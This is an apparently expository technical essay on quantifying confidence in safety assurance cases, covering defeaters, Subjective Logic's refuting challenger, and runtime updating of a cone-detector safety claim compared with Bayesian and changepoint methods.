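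### What does resolving a doubt earn?

Suppose reviewers worry that the cone detector's camera overheats, and the engineers show that it doesn't. Should confidence end up higher than it was before anyone raised the worry? Diemert distinguishes three readings:

- On the eliminative reading, resolving the doubt earns extra belief in the claim.
- On the deductive reading, resolving it only restores the belief that it took away.
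- On the strict reading, any unresolved doubt defeats the claim completely, however weak the doubt is and however well other evidence supports the claim.

An engineer may use different readings in different parts of one argument. The strict reading might appeal to people who work on systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

The eliminative reading follows Goodenough and colleagues. Diemert warns that it can give a claim full belief without any direct evidence, just because every listed doubt has been removed. It also gives people an incentive to list doubts that are easy to dismiss. The deductive reading avoids these problems and can still use the work that went into resolving a doubt. If the engineers resolve the doubt about wet roads by running 20 tests in the rain, they can withdraw it and add the 20 results to the evidence by cumulative fusion, so the extra belief comes from the tests.

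Diemert also argues that a method with defeaters should measure "belief" on a scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", with complete uncertainty in the middle. Confidence that stops at zero can't represent that a defeater has shown a claim to be false. However, a single scale brings back the problem of the two versions of 0.5.

### Requirements for a numerical method

From these ideas Diemert derives eleven requirements. An earlier paper, *Certus* (2025), refers to twelve, but he has since dropped one as redundant. The main ones are:

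- A defeater that has some credibility must lower belief in the claim it challenges.
- Engineers must be able to give defeaters different weights, separately from how credible they are.
- Resolving a defeater must never lower belief in the claim.
- A claim may reach full belief only if all its defeaters are resolved.
- Engineers must be able to assign a belief to a defeater that remains open, and the method must carry its effect up through the argument.
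- If a defeater becomes more credible, belief in the claim must fall or stay the same. If a counterargument becomes more credible, belief in the defeater must fall or stay the same.

The weights exist because two equally well-founded doubts can differ in importance. It may be certain that the test team lost some of its records and that it tested the wrong software, but the second problem is much worse for the claim.

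These requirements mostly fix the direction in which belief moves and barely constrain how far it moves. A method could satisfy them and still subtract far too little belief for a serious doubt, so they help catch obvious mistakes but don't ensure that the resulting numbers are accurate.

### Defeaters in a Bayesian network

To try out the requirements, Diemert extended a Bayesian-network method by Hobbs and Lloyd. He added the defeaters to the table that gives the belief in a claim for every combination of true and false sub-claims. Each defeater j has a weight w_j between 0 and 1, and a true defeater multiplies belief in the claim by 1 − w_j.

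His example is a claim with two sub-claims, both needed, and two defeaters with weights of 0.8 and 0.7. Even if everything goes well, he allows belief in the claim to reach only 0.80, because the argument may have left something out. These are the rows of his table in which both sub-claims are true:

| Defeater with weight 0.8 | Defeater with weight 0.7 | Belief in the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
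| False | False | 0.80 |
| False | True | 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| True | False | 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| True | True | 0.80 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.05 |

If the engineers are unsure whether a defeater is true, the network averages the rows, weighted by their belief in the defeater. Suppose they have ruled out the defeater with weight 0.8 and have a belief of 0.3 in the other, which has weight 0.7. Belief in the claim is 0.80 if this second defeater is false and 0.24 if it is true, so the average is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.63. Multiplying 0.80 by 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 gives the same answer. A defeater with weight w and belief p therefore multiplies belief in the claim by 1 − w·p.

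Diemert says that this extension follows the deductive reading, but one of his examples shows that it does so only when the claim has supporting evidence. The example is a claim in a safety case for adaptive cruise control that the system can affect the car only through the brakes and the engine. No evidence supports this claim, and a defeater suggests that the system might unintentionally interfere with the car's electronics. Diemert gives the defeater a belief of 0.20 and a weight of 1. The formula starts from full belief in the claim and multiplies it by 0.80, so a claim with no evidence and one open doubt gets a belief of 0.80. If the engineers resolved the doubt, belief would rise to 1.

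On the deductive reading, belief in this claim could not exceed 0.5, the point of complete uncertainty on his scale. Diemert applies this limit later in the dissertation, when he assesses the same claim with his own method, Certus, and leans slightly toward disbelief. In the network, limiting the claim to 0.5 would lower belief in the top claim only from 0.67 to 0.63, because he gave the claim little weight. The effect would be larger for a claim with more weight.

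### The skeptical and refuting challengers

In Subjective Logic, a claim without evidence has the opinion (0, 0, 1), which makes it easy to distinguish from a claim that the engineers believe. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) formally defines defeaters and uses Subjective Logic to carry their effects through an argument.

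They introduced two operators, the skeptical challenger and the refuting challenger. Each combines an opinion about the challenge with an opinion about its target. Herd and Heinemann explain that the more we believe the challenge, the more mass moves away from belief in the target. The refuting challenger, written ⊠, moves this mass to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. They mention the skeptical challenger without defining it. Its name suggests that it moves belief to uncertainty instead.

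Herd and Heinemann describe the refuting challenger in words and say that it moves mass in proportion to belief in the challenge. If c is that belief, the simplest formula that fits their description is:

- b' = b(1 − c)
- d' = d + b·c
- u' = u

The three new numbers still add up to 1 because disbelief gains what belief loses. If a claim has the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the challenge has a belief of 0.3, belief in the claim falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The lost 0.24 goes to disbelief, so the new opinion is (0.56, 0.34, 0.1). With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability drops from 0.85 to 0.61.

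Converting the opinions to counts shows how drastic this is. With W = 2, the original opinion corresponds to 16 successes and 2 failures, and the new one to 11.2 successes and 6.8 failures. The total is still 18, so the operator has in effect turned 4.8 successes into failures, although nobody has observed a new failure. If we instead treated the challenge as ordinary evidence against the claim, with the opinion (0, 0.3, 0.7), and used cumulative fusion, belief would fall only from 0.80 to 0.77.

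### How well does the operator meet the requirements?

The formula lowers belief whenever belief is above zero and the challenge has some credibility, and a stronger challenge lowers it further. If the engineers refute the challenge completely, c becomes 0 and the original opinion returns, with no added belief. This fits the deductive reading. To apply the strict reading instead, engineers could set c to 1 for every open doubt.

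The engineers have to keep the original opinion and recalculate from it when c changes. The challenged opinion (0.56, 0.34, 0.1) doesn't show how much of its disbelief came from the challenge, so nobody can undo the challenge from that opinion alone.

The formula has no built-in weight, but an engineer could add one by replacing c with w·c, where w is the weight of the defeater. Belief in the claim is then b(1 − w·c), the same reduction as in Diemert's network. With a weight of 0.7, the challenge in the example would lower belief from 0.80 to 0.63 instead of 0.56.

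The effects of several challenges multiply, so ten doubts with a belief of only 0.05 each would reduce belief from 0.80 to 0.48. This makes sense if the doubts are independent and any one of them would refute the claim. But if ten reviewers have written down the same doubt in different words, the calculation counts it ten times. Cumulative fusion also overcounts duplicated evidence, but there the error makes people too confident.

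The formula works badly for claims with little support. If a claim has the opinion (0, 0, 1), there is no belief to move, so even a challenge that is certainly true changes nothing. In Diemert's description of the deductive reading, however, even a slightly credible defeater against an unsupported claim should push the claim slightly towards "false". A claim with the opinion (0.2, 0, 0.8) would become (0, 0.2, 0.8) if a rebutting defeater were certainly true. With a base rate of 0.5, its projected probability would be 0.4, although we would know that the claim was false.

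Conditional deduction, the operator that Herd and colleagues use for the links in an argument, avoids this problem. We can treat the defeater as a premise, so that the claim is certainly false if the defeater is true and keeps its original opinion if the defeater is false. A certain defeater then gives (0, 1, 0), whatever the earlier evidence was. If the defeater in the earlier example has belief 0.3 and disbelief 0.7, the result is 0.7 × (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.56, 0.37, 0.07). Belief is the same as with the refuting challenger, but some of the uncertainty has also become disbelief. The two operators hardly differ for a well-tested claim, but deduction is much better at expressing a refutation when the claim has little evidence.

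If an engineer writes down a defeater that nobody has examined and honestly gives it the opinion (0, 0, 1), c is 0 and the defeater has no effect. For his network, Diemert instead recommends assuming that an unassessed open defeater is true, or perhaps using 0.5 as a more practical default. With the formula for the refuting challenger, a team could keep its confidence high by never looking into its doubts. Using the defeater's projected probability in place of c would prevent this, since an unexamined doubt with a base rate of 0.5 would then remove half of the belief.

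Somebody has to decide how credible each doubt is. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers handle defeaters in an ad hoc way and document them inconsistently. They propose a standard card for each defeater, which records who raised it and why, how severe and how likely it is, and what became of it. In one of their examples, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. A figure such as c = 0.3 would be hard to defend without such a record, because a later reviewer couldn't tell whether it came from weather data or a guess.

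### Should an undercutting doubt create disbelief?

According to Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues hold that a claim is false if a defeater against it is valid. In their 2012 report, however, this applies only to rebutting defeaters. An undercutting or undermining defeater only removes a reason to believe the claim, as when a team learns it tested the wrong version of the detector.

The worry about wet roads is an undercutting doubt. An engineer who wanted to turn it into uncertainty could use Jøsang's discounting operator, which Oren and colleagues also adopt for hearsay. Here a doubt of 0.3 means a trust of 0.7 in the evidence. This gives the same result as conditional deduction with an empty opinion for the case in which the doubt is justified. The table compares three ways of applying the doubt to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with a base rate of 0.5:

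| Method | Opinion about the claim | Projected probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative fusion with (0, 0.3, 0.7) | (0.767, 0.137, 0.096) | 0.815 |
| Refuting challenger | (0.56, 0.34, 0.10) | 0.61 |
| Discounting | (0.56, 0.07, 0.37) | 0.745 |

Discounting and the refuting challenger leave the same belief, but the engineers need to run tests on wet roads in the first case and make a repair in the second. Engineers who see only the belief might spend weeks looking for a fault that isn't there.

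The choice also affects how quickly confidence recovers. Suppose the team runs 20 tests on wet roads and the detector passes them all. If the team withdraws the doubt and adds the results to the original opinion, it gets (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). If it forgets to withdraw the doubt and adds the results to the current opinion, discounting gives about the same belief, 0.91, but the refuting challenger gives only 0.78, because the 4.8 invented failures are still in the count.

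The argument for creating disbelief anyway is that developers should prove their system is safe, so an unanswered doubt should count against it. With a base rate of 0.5, half of any uncertainty counts in the system's favor, which is generous. But engineers can be cautious without inventing failures by choosing a lower base rate. With a base rate of 0.1, the projected probability is 0.60 after discounting and 0.57 after the refuting challenger, so the two methods are almost equally cautious, and the discounted opinion still shows that the problem is a lack of evidence.

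Herd and Heinemann make a similar distinction. They use the refuting challenger for violations reported by a monitor in a moving car because they regard a violation as specific counter-evidence rather than a source of uncertainty. By that standard, the refuting challenger is the wrong operator for the worry about wet roads. Engineers therefore need to record each defeater's type as well as its strength, since they can't tell from a belief of 0.3 in a defeater whether the lost belief should become disbelief or uncertainty.

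## 2026: updating a safety claim while the system runs

Before a system goes into use, engineers can record only the doubts they think of. Once in use, the system encounters conditions that nobody considered, and these can make its safety case false.

In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals, the requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. A safety case that assumed prompt answers would have held for years before failing in this outage.

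Herd and Heinemann list other ways an argument can become outdated. Images from the road may come to differ from the training data, the requirements may change, or new technology may invalidate assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. They trace the idea of a "dynamic safety case", which engineers keep revising with data from operation, to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli.

### Safety performance indicators

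UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires developers to watch for such problems using safety performance indicators (SPIs). Its third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain why each part matters. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough if other sensors find them, so the 1% means little without a threshold. Ride smoothness is useful to measure, but it isn't an SPI unless some safety claim depends on it.

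Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn earlier, for example by counting near misses or pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends checking leading indicators' predictions against later outcomes.

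Under the definition in UL 4600, a violated SPI means that its claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. A recent recall shows how this could happen with traffic cones. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes this to failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). An indicator that counts missed cones could catch the first problem but not the second. In April, cars had also driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars in June.

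Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One detects when the system causes a loss even though no indicator lower in the safety case showed a violation.

A single bad event does not always violate a safety claim. If a safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometers, Koopman and Kane would check the whole fleet's record before concluding that the claim is false. The threshold can also cover a period of time. Diemert gives the example of a near-miss score that should not exceed 10 in 30 days. The score gives extra weight to near misses with pedestrians and cyclists.

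*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learned components, observes that most monitors report only whether the system has violated a constraint. These monitors do not report how much confidence remains, which Herd and Heinemann try to calculate with Subjective Logic.

### The cone detector and its monitor

The detector is YOLOv8, a neural network that finds objects in images. It ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, on construction sites in various environmental conditions. The claim being updated is about how well the model performs. The evidence for it before deployment is a test in which the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With a prior weight of W = 2, this gives the opinion (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008).

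An uncertainty of 0.0008 is very low for a detector that has been tested only in simulation. Herd and Heinemann manually add uncertainty to the opinion to account for factors such as the unknown quality of the dataset. The amount added strongly affects how much new evidence counts. For example, if an engineer raises the uncertainty to 0.1 and reduces belief and disbelief in proportion, the opinion becomes (0.861, 0.039, 0.1). That is equivalent to 18 observations instead of 2,440, so ten new camera frames would carry more than half as much weight as the entire test.

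The monitor then works as follows:

1. In each frame, it counts the cones within a set distance of the car, and how many of them the detector missed.
2. If the detector missed at least half of them, the frame is a violation. Otherwise it is a success.
3. After ten frames, the monitor converts the successes and violations to an opinion in the usual way, with W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5.
4. It starts again with the next ten frames, so the windows never overlap.

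Ten good frames give the opinion (0.833, 0, 0.167), and nine good frames with one violation give (0.75, 0.083, 0.167).

The threshold is loose compared with the test result. If every frame contained ten cones and the detector missed four of them, it would find only 60% of the cones, and the monitor would never report a violation. Yet missing the only cone in a frame counts as a violation. Adding the test's successes to the monitor's therefore combines two different quantities, since the test counted cones found and the monitor counts frames in which the detector finds more than half of the cones.

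A frame without cones also counts as a success. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the claim starts at (0.9, 0, 0.1). A minute on an empty road would add 600 successes and raise belief to 0.997, although the detector had nothing to find. Engineers could easily fix this by skipping empty frames.

### The update rule step by step

Let ω be the current opinion about the claim and ω_SPI the monitor's opinion from the latest window. Herd and Heinemann calculate the new opinion ω' like this:

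ω' = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Cumulative fusion (⊕) first adds the window's counts to those behind the claim. Negation (¬) then turns the monitor's opinion into a challenge, which the refuting challenger (⊠) applies to the fused opinion. The numbers below use the same simple formula as before, in which the challenger moves a share of belief equal to the belief in the challenge.

Suppose the claim starts at (0.9, 0, 0.1), which is equivalent to 18 successes, and the next window is clean. Fusion raises the total to 28 successes, which gives (0.933, 0, 0.067). The negated monitor opinion is (0, 0.833, 0.167). Because its belief is 0, the challenger does not change the fused opinion.

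Now suppose that one of the ten frames is a violation:

- **Fusion** gives 27 successes and one failure, or (0.900, 0.033, 0.067).
- **Negation** turns the monitor's opinion into (0.083, 0.75, 0.167), so the challenge has a belief of 1/12.
- **The challenger** moves 1/12 of the 0.900, which is 0.075, to disbelief. The new opinion is (0.825, 0.108, 0.067).

The rule uses the bad frame twice, first as an ordinary failure and then as a challenge. The result is equivalent to 24.75 successes and 3.25 failures, so one bad frame has the effect of 3.25 failures.

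More violations in the same window have a rapidly growing effect:

| Violations in ten frames | After fusion | After the challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.933, 0, 0.067) | (0.933, 0, 0.067) |
| 1 | (0.900, 0.033, 0.067) | (0.825, 0.108, 0.067) |
| 2 | (0.867, 0.067, 0.067) | (0.722, 0.211, 0.067) |
| 5 | (0.767, 0.167, 0.067) | (0.447, 0.486, 0.067) |
| 10 | (0.600, 0.333, 0.067) | (0.100, 0.833, 0.067) |

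Uncertainty is the same in every row because it depends only on the number of frames.

One violation lowers belief from 0.9 to 0.825. Clean windows then raise it to 0.869, 0.895 and 0.913, so it takes three to get back above 0.9. The projected probability, which falls from 0.95 to 0.858, takes six clean windows to recover. At ten frames a second, six windows last only six seconds.

The penalty also depends on the length of the window, and nothing about the detector determines which length is right. One violation in a window of 100 frames would give the challenge a belief of only 1/102, so the challenger would move about 1% of the belief instead of 8%.

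### What the simulations showed

In the main scenario, the detector got several cones wrong, probably because their placement hid some of them. Belief in the claim dropped along with the monitor's belief and then recovered slowly. Disbelief rose during the violations, and uncertainty fell over the whole run. By the end, the Beta distribution for the claim was narrower than at the start, but belief in the claim was lower.

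Herd and Heinemann also show three shorter comparisons. In one, an uncertain opinion with high belief became more certain, with lower belief, as violations accumulated. In another, a stretch without violations raised belief and reduced uncertainty. In the third, a short drive at night left the claim fairly uncertain because the monitor had collected few frames.

These results show that the rule runs on the output of a real detector and behaves as its formula predicts. They are much weaker evidence that anyone should trust the confidence it produces. Fusion reduces uncertainty after every window, whatever the detector does, so the falling uncertainty is not evidence about the detector. The night drive ended with more uncertainty because it was short. A daytime drive with the same number of frames and the same starting opinion would have ended with the same uncertainty.

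The results are mostly curves, with no score for how accurate the confidence was. A useful test would check whether the detector did worse on later drives when belief was low than when it was high. Herd and Heinemann also ran no other update rule on the same frames, so the curves cannot show that theirs gives better warnings than a simpler one. They could have compared their rule with the method in Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which uses safety measurements to revise estimates of operational risk, with an aviation system as its example. Herd and Heinemann discuss that paper and call the two approaches complementary.

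The simulator also gave the monitor the true position of every cone, which a car on the road does not have. A real monitor would have to compare the camera with another sensor or with a map of planned roadworks, or wait for people to label the recordings. Another sensor can miss the same cones as the camera, and the monitor would then report a success. Labels that arrive a week later would be too late to support an immediate penalty.

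A related problem is that the simulator's data include cones that are completely hidden behind others. If the monitor counts such a cone as missed, it penalizes the detector for failing to detect something that no camera could capture from that position. Such a miss should reduce confidence if the claim is that the car will have information about every cone, but not if the claim is that the detector recognizes the cones in view.

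### Testing the two aims

Herd and Heinemann's two aims are that confidence should rise gradually without violations, and that any violation should have an immediate negative effect on it. Here is how the rule treats three different starting opinions:

| Opinion before | After a clean window | After a window with one violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.833, 0, 0.167) | (0.688, 0.146, 0.167) |
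| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.667, 0.267, 0.067) | (0.581, 0.353, 0.067) |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.933, 0, 0.067) | (0.825, 0.108, 0.067) |

Clean windows raise belief in every row, but the rise is gradual only if the claim already has a good deal of evidence. If nothing is known about the claim, ten good frames raise belief from 0 to 0.833. This fits badly with Herd and Heinemann's own view that the absence of violations is only weak evidence.

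The second aim fails in two of the three rows if we compare the new opinion with the old one. A window with a violation raises belief from 0 to 0.69 in the first row and from 0.5 to 0.58 in the second, because the nine good frames add more belief than the bad frame removes. If a claim's earlier evidence is all successes and W = 2, a window with one violation raises belief when there are six or fewer earlier successes and lowers it when there are seven or more.

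Herd and Heinemann write that "violations cannot increase claim belief". This is true if it means that belief ends up lower than it would have if all ten frames had been good. It is also true of the challenger alone, which can only reduce the belief produced by fusion. But the update as a whole can increase belief even when some frames contain violations.

Whether this rise in belief is a fault depends on what a bad frame means. If it is one observation among many, nine good frames out of ten could reasonably encourage someone who knew nothing about the detector. But under UL 4600 a violation means that the claim is false, so belief should not go up. Herd and Heinemann use the standard's term for each bad frame but treat the frames more like a sample. An engineer could resolve this by calling the frames observations and reserving "violation" for a window, or a longer period, with too many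 bad frames.

If a fleet operator sets an alarm for drops in belief, it will not go off when a violation occurs under a claim with little evidence, such as a claim about a type of road the cars have just started driving on. An alarm for rises in disbelief works better in the first row, where disbelief rises from 0 to 0.146, but not in the second, where it falls from 0.4 to 0.35. The safest alarm would be triggered directly by the monitor's violations, with the updated opinion used for slower decisions.

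An engineer could meet the second aim literally by skipping fusion for any window that contains a violation and applying only the challenger. The opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) would then become (0.825, 0.075, 0.1), and belief could never rise after a violation. But a violation would not change a vacuous opinion.

### Thresholds, windows and old evidence

Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds, which may need a lot of tuning and validation. They also mention the computing power that a real-time monitor would need.

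They suggest that operators could respond when disbelief passes some limit, such as by adding human oversight or excluding certain situations. To prevent the system from switching back and forth, operators could require disbelief to stay above the limit for a minimum number of observations. But this can cancel the immediate penalty for a violation. In the worked example, one violation raises disbelief from 0 to 0.108, and the next clean window reduces it to 0.081. An operator who acts only if disbelief stays above 0.1 for two windows would not respond to that violation.

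The method also assumes that the windows are independent, although the last frames of one window and the first of the next show nearly the same scene. If a cone stays hidden for 30 frames, the rule may apply three penalties for a single problem. Herd and Heinemann plan to model the correlation between windows in later work.

A method for keeping safety cases up to date also shouldn't rely on old evidence forever, but the rule counts a good frame from last summer as much as one from this morning. Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting evidence over time so that uncertainty grows again when nothing new comes in. For example, halving the 28 successes behind (0.933, 0, 0.067) would give (0.875, 0, 0.125). Somebody would have to decide how fast to discount, and a software update that changes the detector can make earlier evidence outdated overnight.

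Good results from one setting can also hide problems in another. If most of the driving is by day, daytime frames will dominate an opinion about a claim that also covers night driving. Separate claims for day and night would help, but *CUBICS* notes that the conditions at a given moment, such as whether it is raining, may themselves be uncertain.

Herd and Heinemann propose a separate sub-claim for lagging indicators such as accident rates. Engineers would update it by cumulative fusion whenever new figures arrive. Leading indicators would challenge a second sub-claim, and both sub-claims would support the same parent claim. The separation is meant to avoid counting the same problem twice, but the two sub-claims would still not be independent, because a badly missed cone can cause both a violation and a crash.

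## How the runtime rule differs from Bayesian updating

The runtime rule first fuses the latest window of camera frames with the record and then applies the refuting challenger. Fusion only adds counts, as ordinary Bayesian updating does, so the entire difference comes from the challenger, although Herd and Heinemann describe the whole update as non-Bayesian. The challenger has no effect after a clean window, so the rule matches Bayesian updating until the first violation.

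If a window of k frames contains s_w violations, belief in the challenge is c = s_w/(k + W). Let R and S be the successes and failures after fusion. An opinion stands for W·b/u successes, and the challenger leaves u unchanged, so it turns the counts into:

- R' = R(1 − c)
- S' = S + c·R

The challenger changes a fraction c of all previously recorded successes to failures. With ten-frame windows and W = 2, a single violation changes one success in twelve. Bayesian updating about a fixed success rate never does this, because it adds a new failure to the record without changing the results of earlier frames.

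All the results below assume the simple formula b' = b(1 − c). Another formula that fits Herd and Heinemann's description would give different figures.

### A long record gives no protection

Here is what happens if we take the cone detector's test counts, 2,334 found and 106 missed, as the starting record and add a ten-frame window with one violation:

| | Bayesian updating | Runtime rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
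| Belief before the window | 0.9558 | 0.9558 |
| Belief after the window | 0.9555 | 0.876 |
| Old and new successes relabeled as failures | 0 | 195 |
| Clean frames needed to recover | 13 | About 4,400 |

In Bayesian updating, one more failure among 2,450 observations changes belief very little. Under the runtime rule, a window with one more failure lowers belief by about a twelfth, however long the record is. Belief after that window cannot exceed 11/12, even if the detector had worked perfectly for years.

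A longer record makes recovery slower. If every earlier frame was a success, belief takes 23 clean frames to return to its previous level after 18 successes, about 500 after 100, and about 42,600 after 1,000, which is over an hour of driving at ten frames a second. The recovery time grows roughly with the square of the record's length, because the challenger relabels more successes and each new success then counts for less. Under Bayesian updating, the same three recoveries take 0, 41 and 491 frames.

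Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty to the test result before the car starts driving, which shortens the recovery. If the added uncertainty shrinks the record to the equivalent of 18 observations, one violation lowers belief from 0.861 to 0.801, and 13 clean frames restore it. Recovery therefore takes either about a second or more than seven minutes, depending on how much uncertainty an engineer adds by hand for a different reason.

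A violation after a long clean stretch may be especially alarming, because it suggests that something has changed. In that case the old successes are no longer relevant, and the engineer should discount them rather than turn 195 of them into failures that didn't happen.

### The same frames can give different answers

Take a detector with 18 earlier successes, and let it process 20 more frames with one violation among them. The record is then 37 successes and one failure. A Bayesian needs nothing else, but the runtime rule also depends on when the violation occurred and where the windows begin and end:

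| How the rule processes the 20 frames | Belief |
| --- | --- |
| Bayesian updating, in any order or grouping | 0.925 |
| One window of 20 frames | 0.883 |
| Two windows of 10, violation in the first | 0.869 |
| Two windows of 10, violation in the second | 0.848 |
| Twenty windows of 1, violation in the first frame | 0.775 |
| Twenty windows of 1, violation in the last frame | 0.617 |

Order matters because the challenger relabels only the successes already in the record. If a clean window comes first, the later challenge relabels a twelfth of its ten successes.

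This has some merit, because a recent violation is better evidence of the detector's current state than an old one if that state can change. The rule at least errs in the right direction, since belief is lower when the violation is more recent.

I can't see a similar defense for the effect of the window length. The challenge has a belief of 1/3 with one-frame windows but only 1/22 with 20-frame windows. Yet an engineer would probably choose the length for other reasons, such as how often the monitor can report. Two teams that monitor identical detectors with different windows could not compare their results.

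### Belief drifts towards zero

The most serious difference appears in the long run. Suppose the detector has a steady rate of one violation per 100 frames. Each cycle then consists of nine clean windows and one window with a violation. Over one cycle the detector adds 99 successes, and the challenger then removes a twelfth of the total:

R_next = (R + 99) × 11/12

This sequence converges to R = 1,089, the solution of R = (R + 99) × 11/12. From then on, the detector gains as many successes in each cycle as the challenger takes away, while the total number of frames keeps growing. After 10,000 frames, starting with no record, belief is 1,089/10,002, or about 0.11, while the Bayesian mean is 0.99, the true share of good frames. After 100,000 frames, belief is about 0.01.

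We can repeat the calculation for any steady rate. If violations are rare and evenly spaced, belief just after the j-th violation is approximately:

b = 11 × [1 − (11/12)^j]/j

The formula no longer depends on the violation rate. Belief is about one half after 17 violations and 0.11 after 100, whether they occur every ten seconds or every 28 hours. Over long periods, the rule mostly counts violations, and the amount of good driving between them has little effect.

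This matters if an operator acts when disbelief passes some limit, as Herd and Heinemann suggest. For any detector with a steady rate of violations, disbelief will eventually pass that limit, even if the rate is well within what the safety case allows. If the safety case tolerates one violation per million frames and the detector has exactly that rate, belief will fall to one half after about 20 days of continuous driving.

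Discounting old evidence, which Herd and Heinemann leave for later work, would stop the drift. If all the counts shrink by 1% before each new window, they level off at a total of 1,000 frames. Belief just after a violation then settles near 0.51 for a detector with one violation per 100 frames, and near 0.87 for a detector with one per 1,000. This is an improvement because the better detector now keeps a higher score, but 0.51 is still an odd score for a detector that gets 99% of its frames right.

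### The case for a prompt response

Herd and Heinemann defend the rule by arguing that a violation calls for prompt action. They therefore put responsiveness ahead of agreement with the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence, and don't present the rule as a way to estimate a success rate. They object that ordinary updates just "add counts and typically increase confidence".

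The objection is fair to the model it addresses, in which the success rate never changes and every frame is another draw from it. But this is only one Bayesian model, and probably a poor one for a car that drives into fog or gets a software update. Before giving up Bayes' rule for speed, it makes sense to check how quickly other Bayesian methods would react.

An engineer can apply Bayes' rule directly to a true-or-false claim, without estimating a rate. Safety engineers already do this for aircraft because testing alone would take too long. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or well over a century with 1,000 copies of the system. In their account, regulators can certify aircraft because they have prior confidence, perhaps 95%, that the system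 contains no critical faults or very few.

Let the claim be "the detector is good enough", with a prior of 0.95. Suppose a good enough detector has a violation in 0.1% of windows, and an inadequate one in 3%. A violation is 30 times as likely if the claim is false. After one violation, the prior odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 30, so confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.39, a much larger drop than the challenger produces.

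A clean window has a probability of 0.999 if the claim is true and 0.97 if it is false, so it raises the odds by only 3%. Confidence takes 116 clean windows, or about two minutes, to return to 0.95. Bayes' rule therefore makes confidence fall sharply after a violation and rise slowly without one, as Herd and Heinemann wanted. The order of the windows makes no difference. In the long run, a detector is confirmed if fewer than about 0.9% of its windows have violations and rejected if more do.

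Bayesian updating requires someone to supply the 0.1% and 3% violation rates. Engineers could estimate them by running good detectors and deliberately damaged ones through the simulator. They would also have to treat related violations as one event. If a single hidden cone causes violations in three consecutive windows and the engineers count each window separately, confidence falls from 0.95 to below 0.001.

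The runtime rule doesn't require these figures, but it still gives each violation a weight. Suppose the detector has a long record, and we read belief as confidence in a true-or-false claim. At a belief of 0.5, a window with one violation divides the odds by about 1.2. At 0.95 it divides them by about 3, and at 0.999 by about 92. The same event therefore counts as weak or very strong evidence depending on how confident the engineer already was, and I doubt anyone would choose such a scale deliberately.

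A Bayesian model can allow for a detector that changes. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method for data whose behavior shifts from time to time. It tracks the "run length", the time since the last change. At each step, either the run continues and its length grows by one, or a change occurs and the length drops to zero. The probability of a change is called the hazard, and in the simplest version it is a constant 1/λ. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates it according to how well the data from that run predicted the latest observation.

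A rough example is a detector with 1,000 clean frames and a hazard of 1/1,000. The example considers only two possibilities, that nothing has changed or that the detector changed immediately before the first bad frame to an unknown success rate. The probability of a bad frame is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

| After 1,000 clean frames | Probability of a change | Expected success rate |
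| --- | --- | --- |
| One bad frame | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Two bad frames in a row | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| One bad frame, then ten clean ones | 0.01 | 0.997 |

One bad frame lowers the expected success rate from 0.999 to 0.78, and a second bad frame makes a change almost certain. If the first bad frame turns out to be a glitch, the old record regains nearly all its influence within one second, because the model keeps the record intact and only re-estimates how much of it still applies. The recovery in the last row would be too fast for an engineer who wants confidence to return slowly even after a glitch.

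Somebody also has to choose the hazard. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains that a smaller λ makes the detector more sensitive. With λ = 100,000 instead of 1,000, the probability of a change is only 0.5% after one bad frame and 63% after two. But λ is the expected number of frames between changes, so engineers can compare it with how often the software, the cameras or the weather change, whereas the runtime rule's penalty of one twelfth corresponds to nothing they could measure. *BLAST* (2025) applies the method to images, using the run length to monitor a stream of them for changes.

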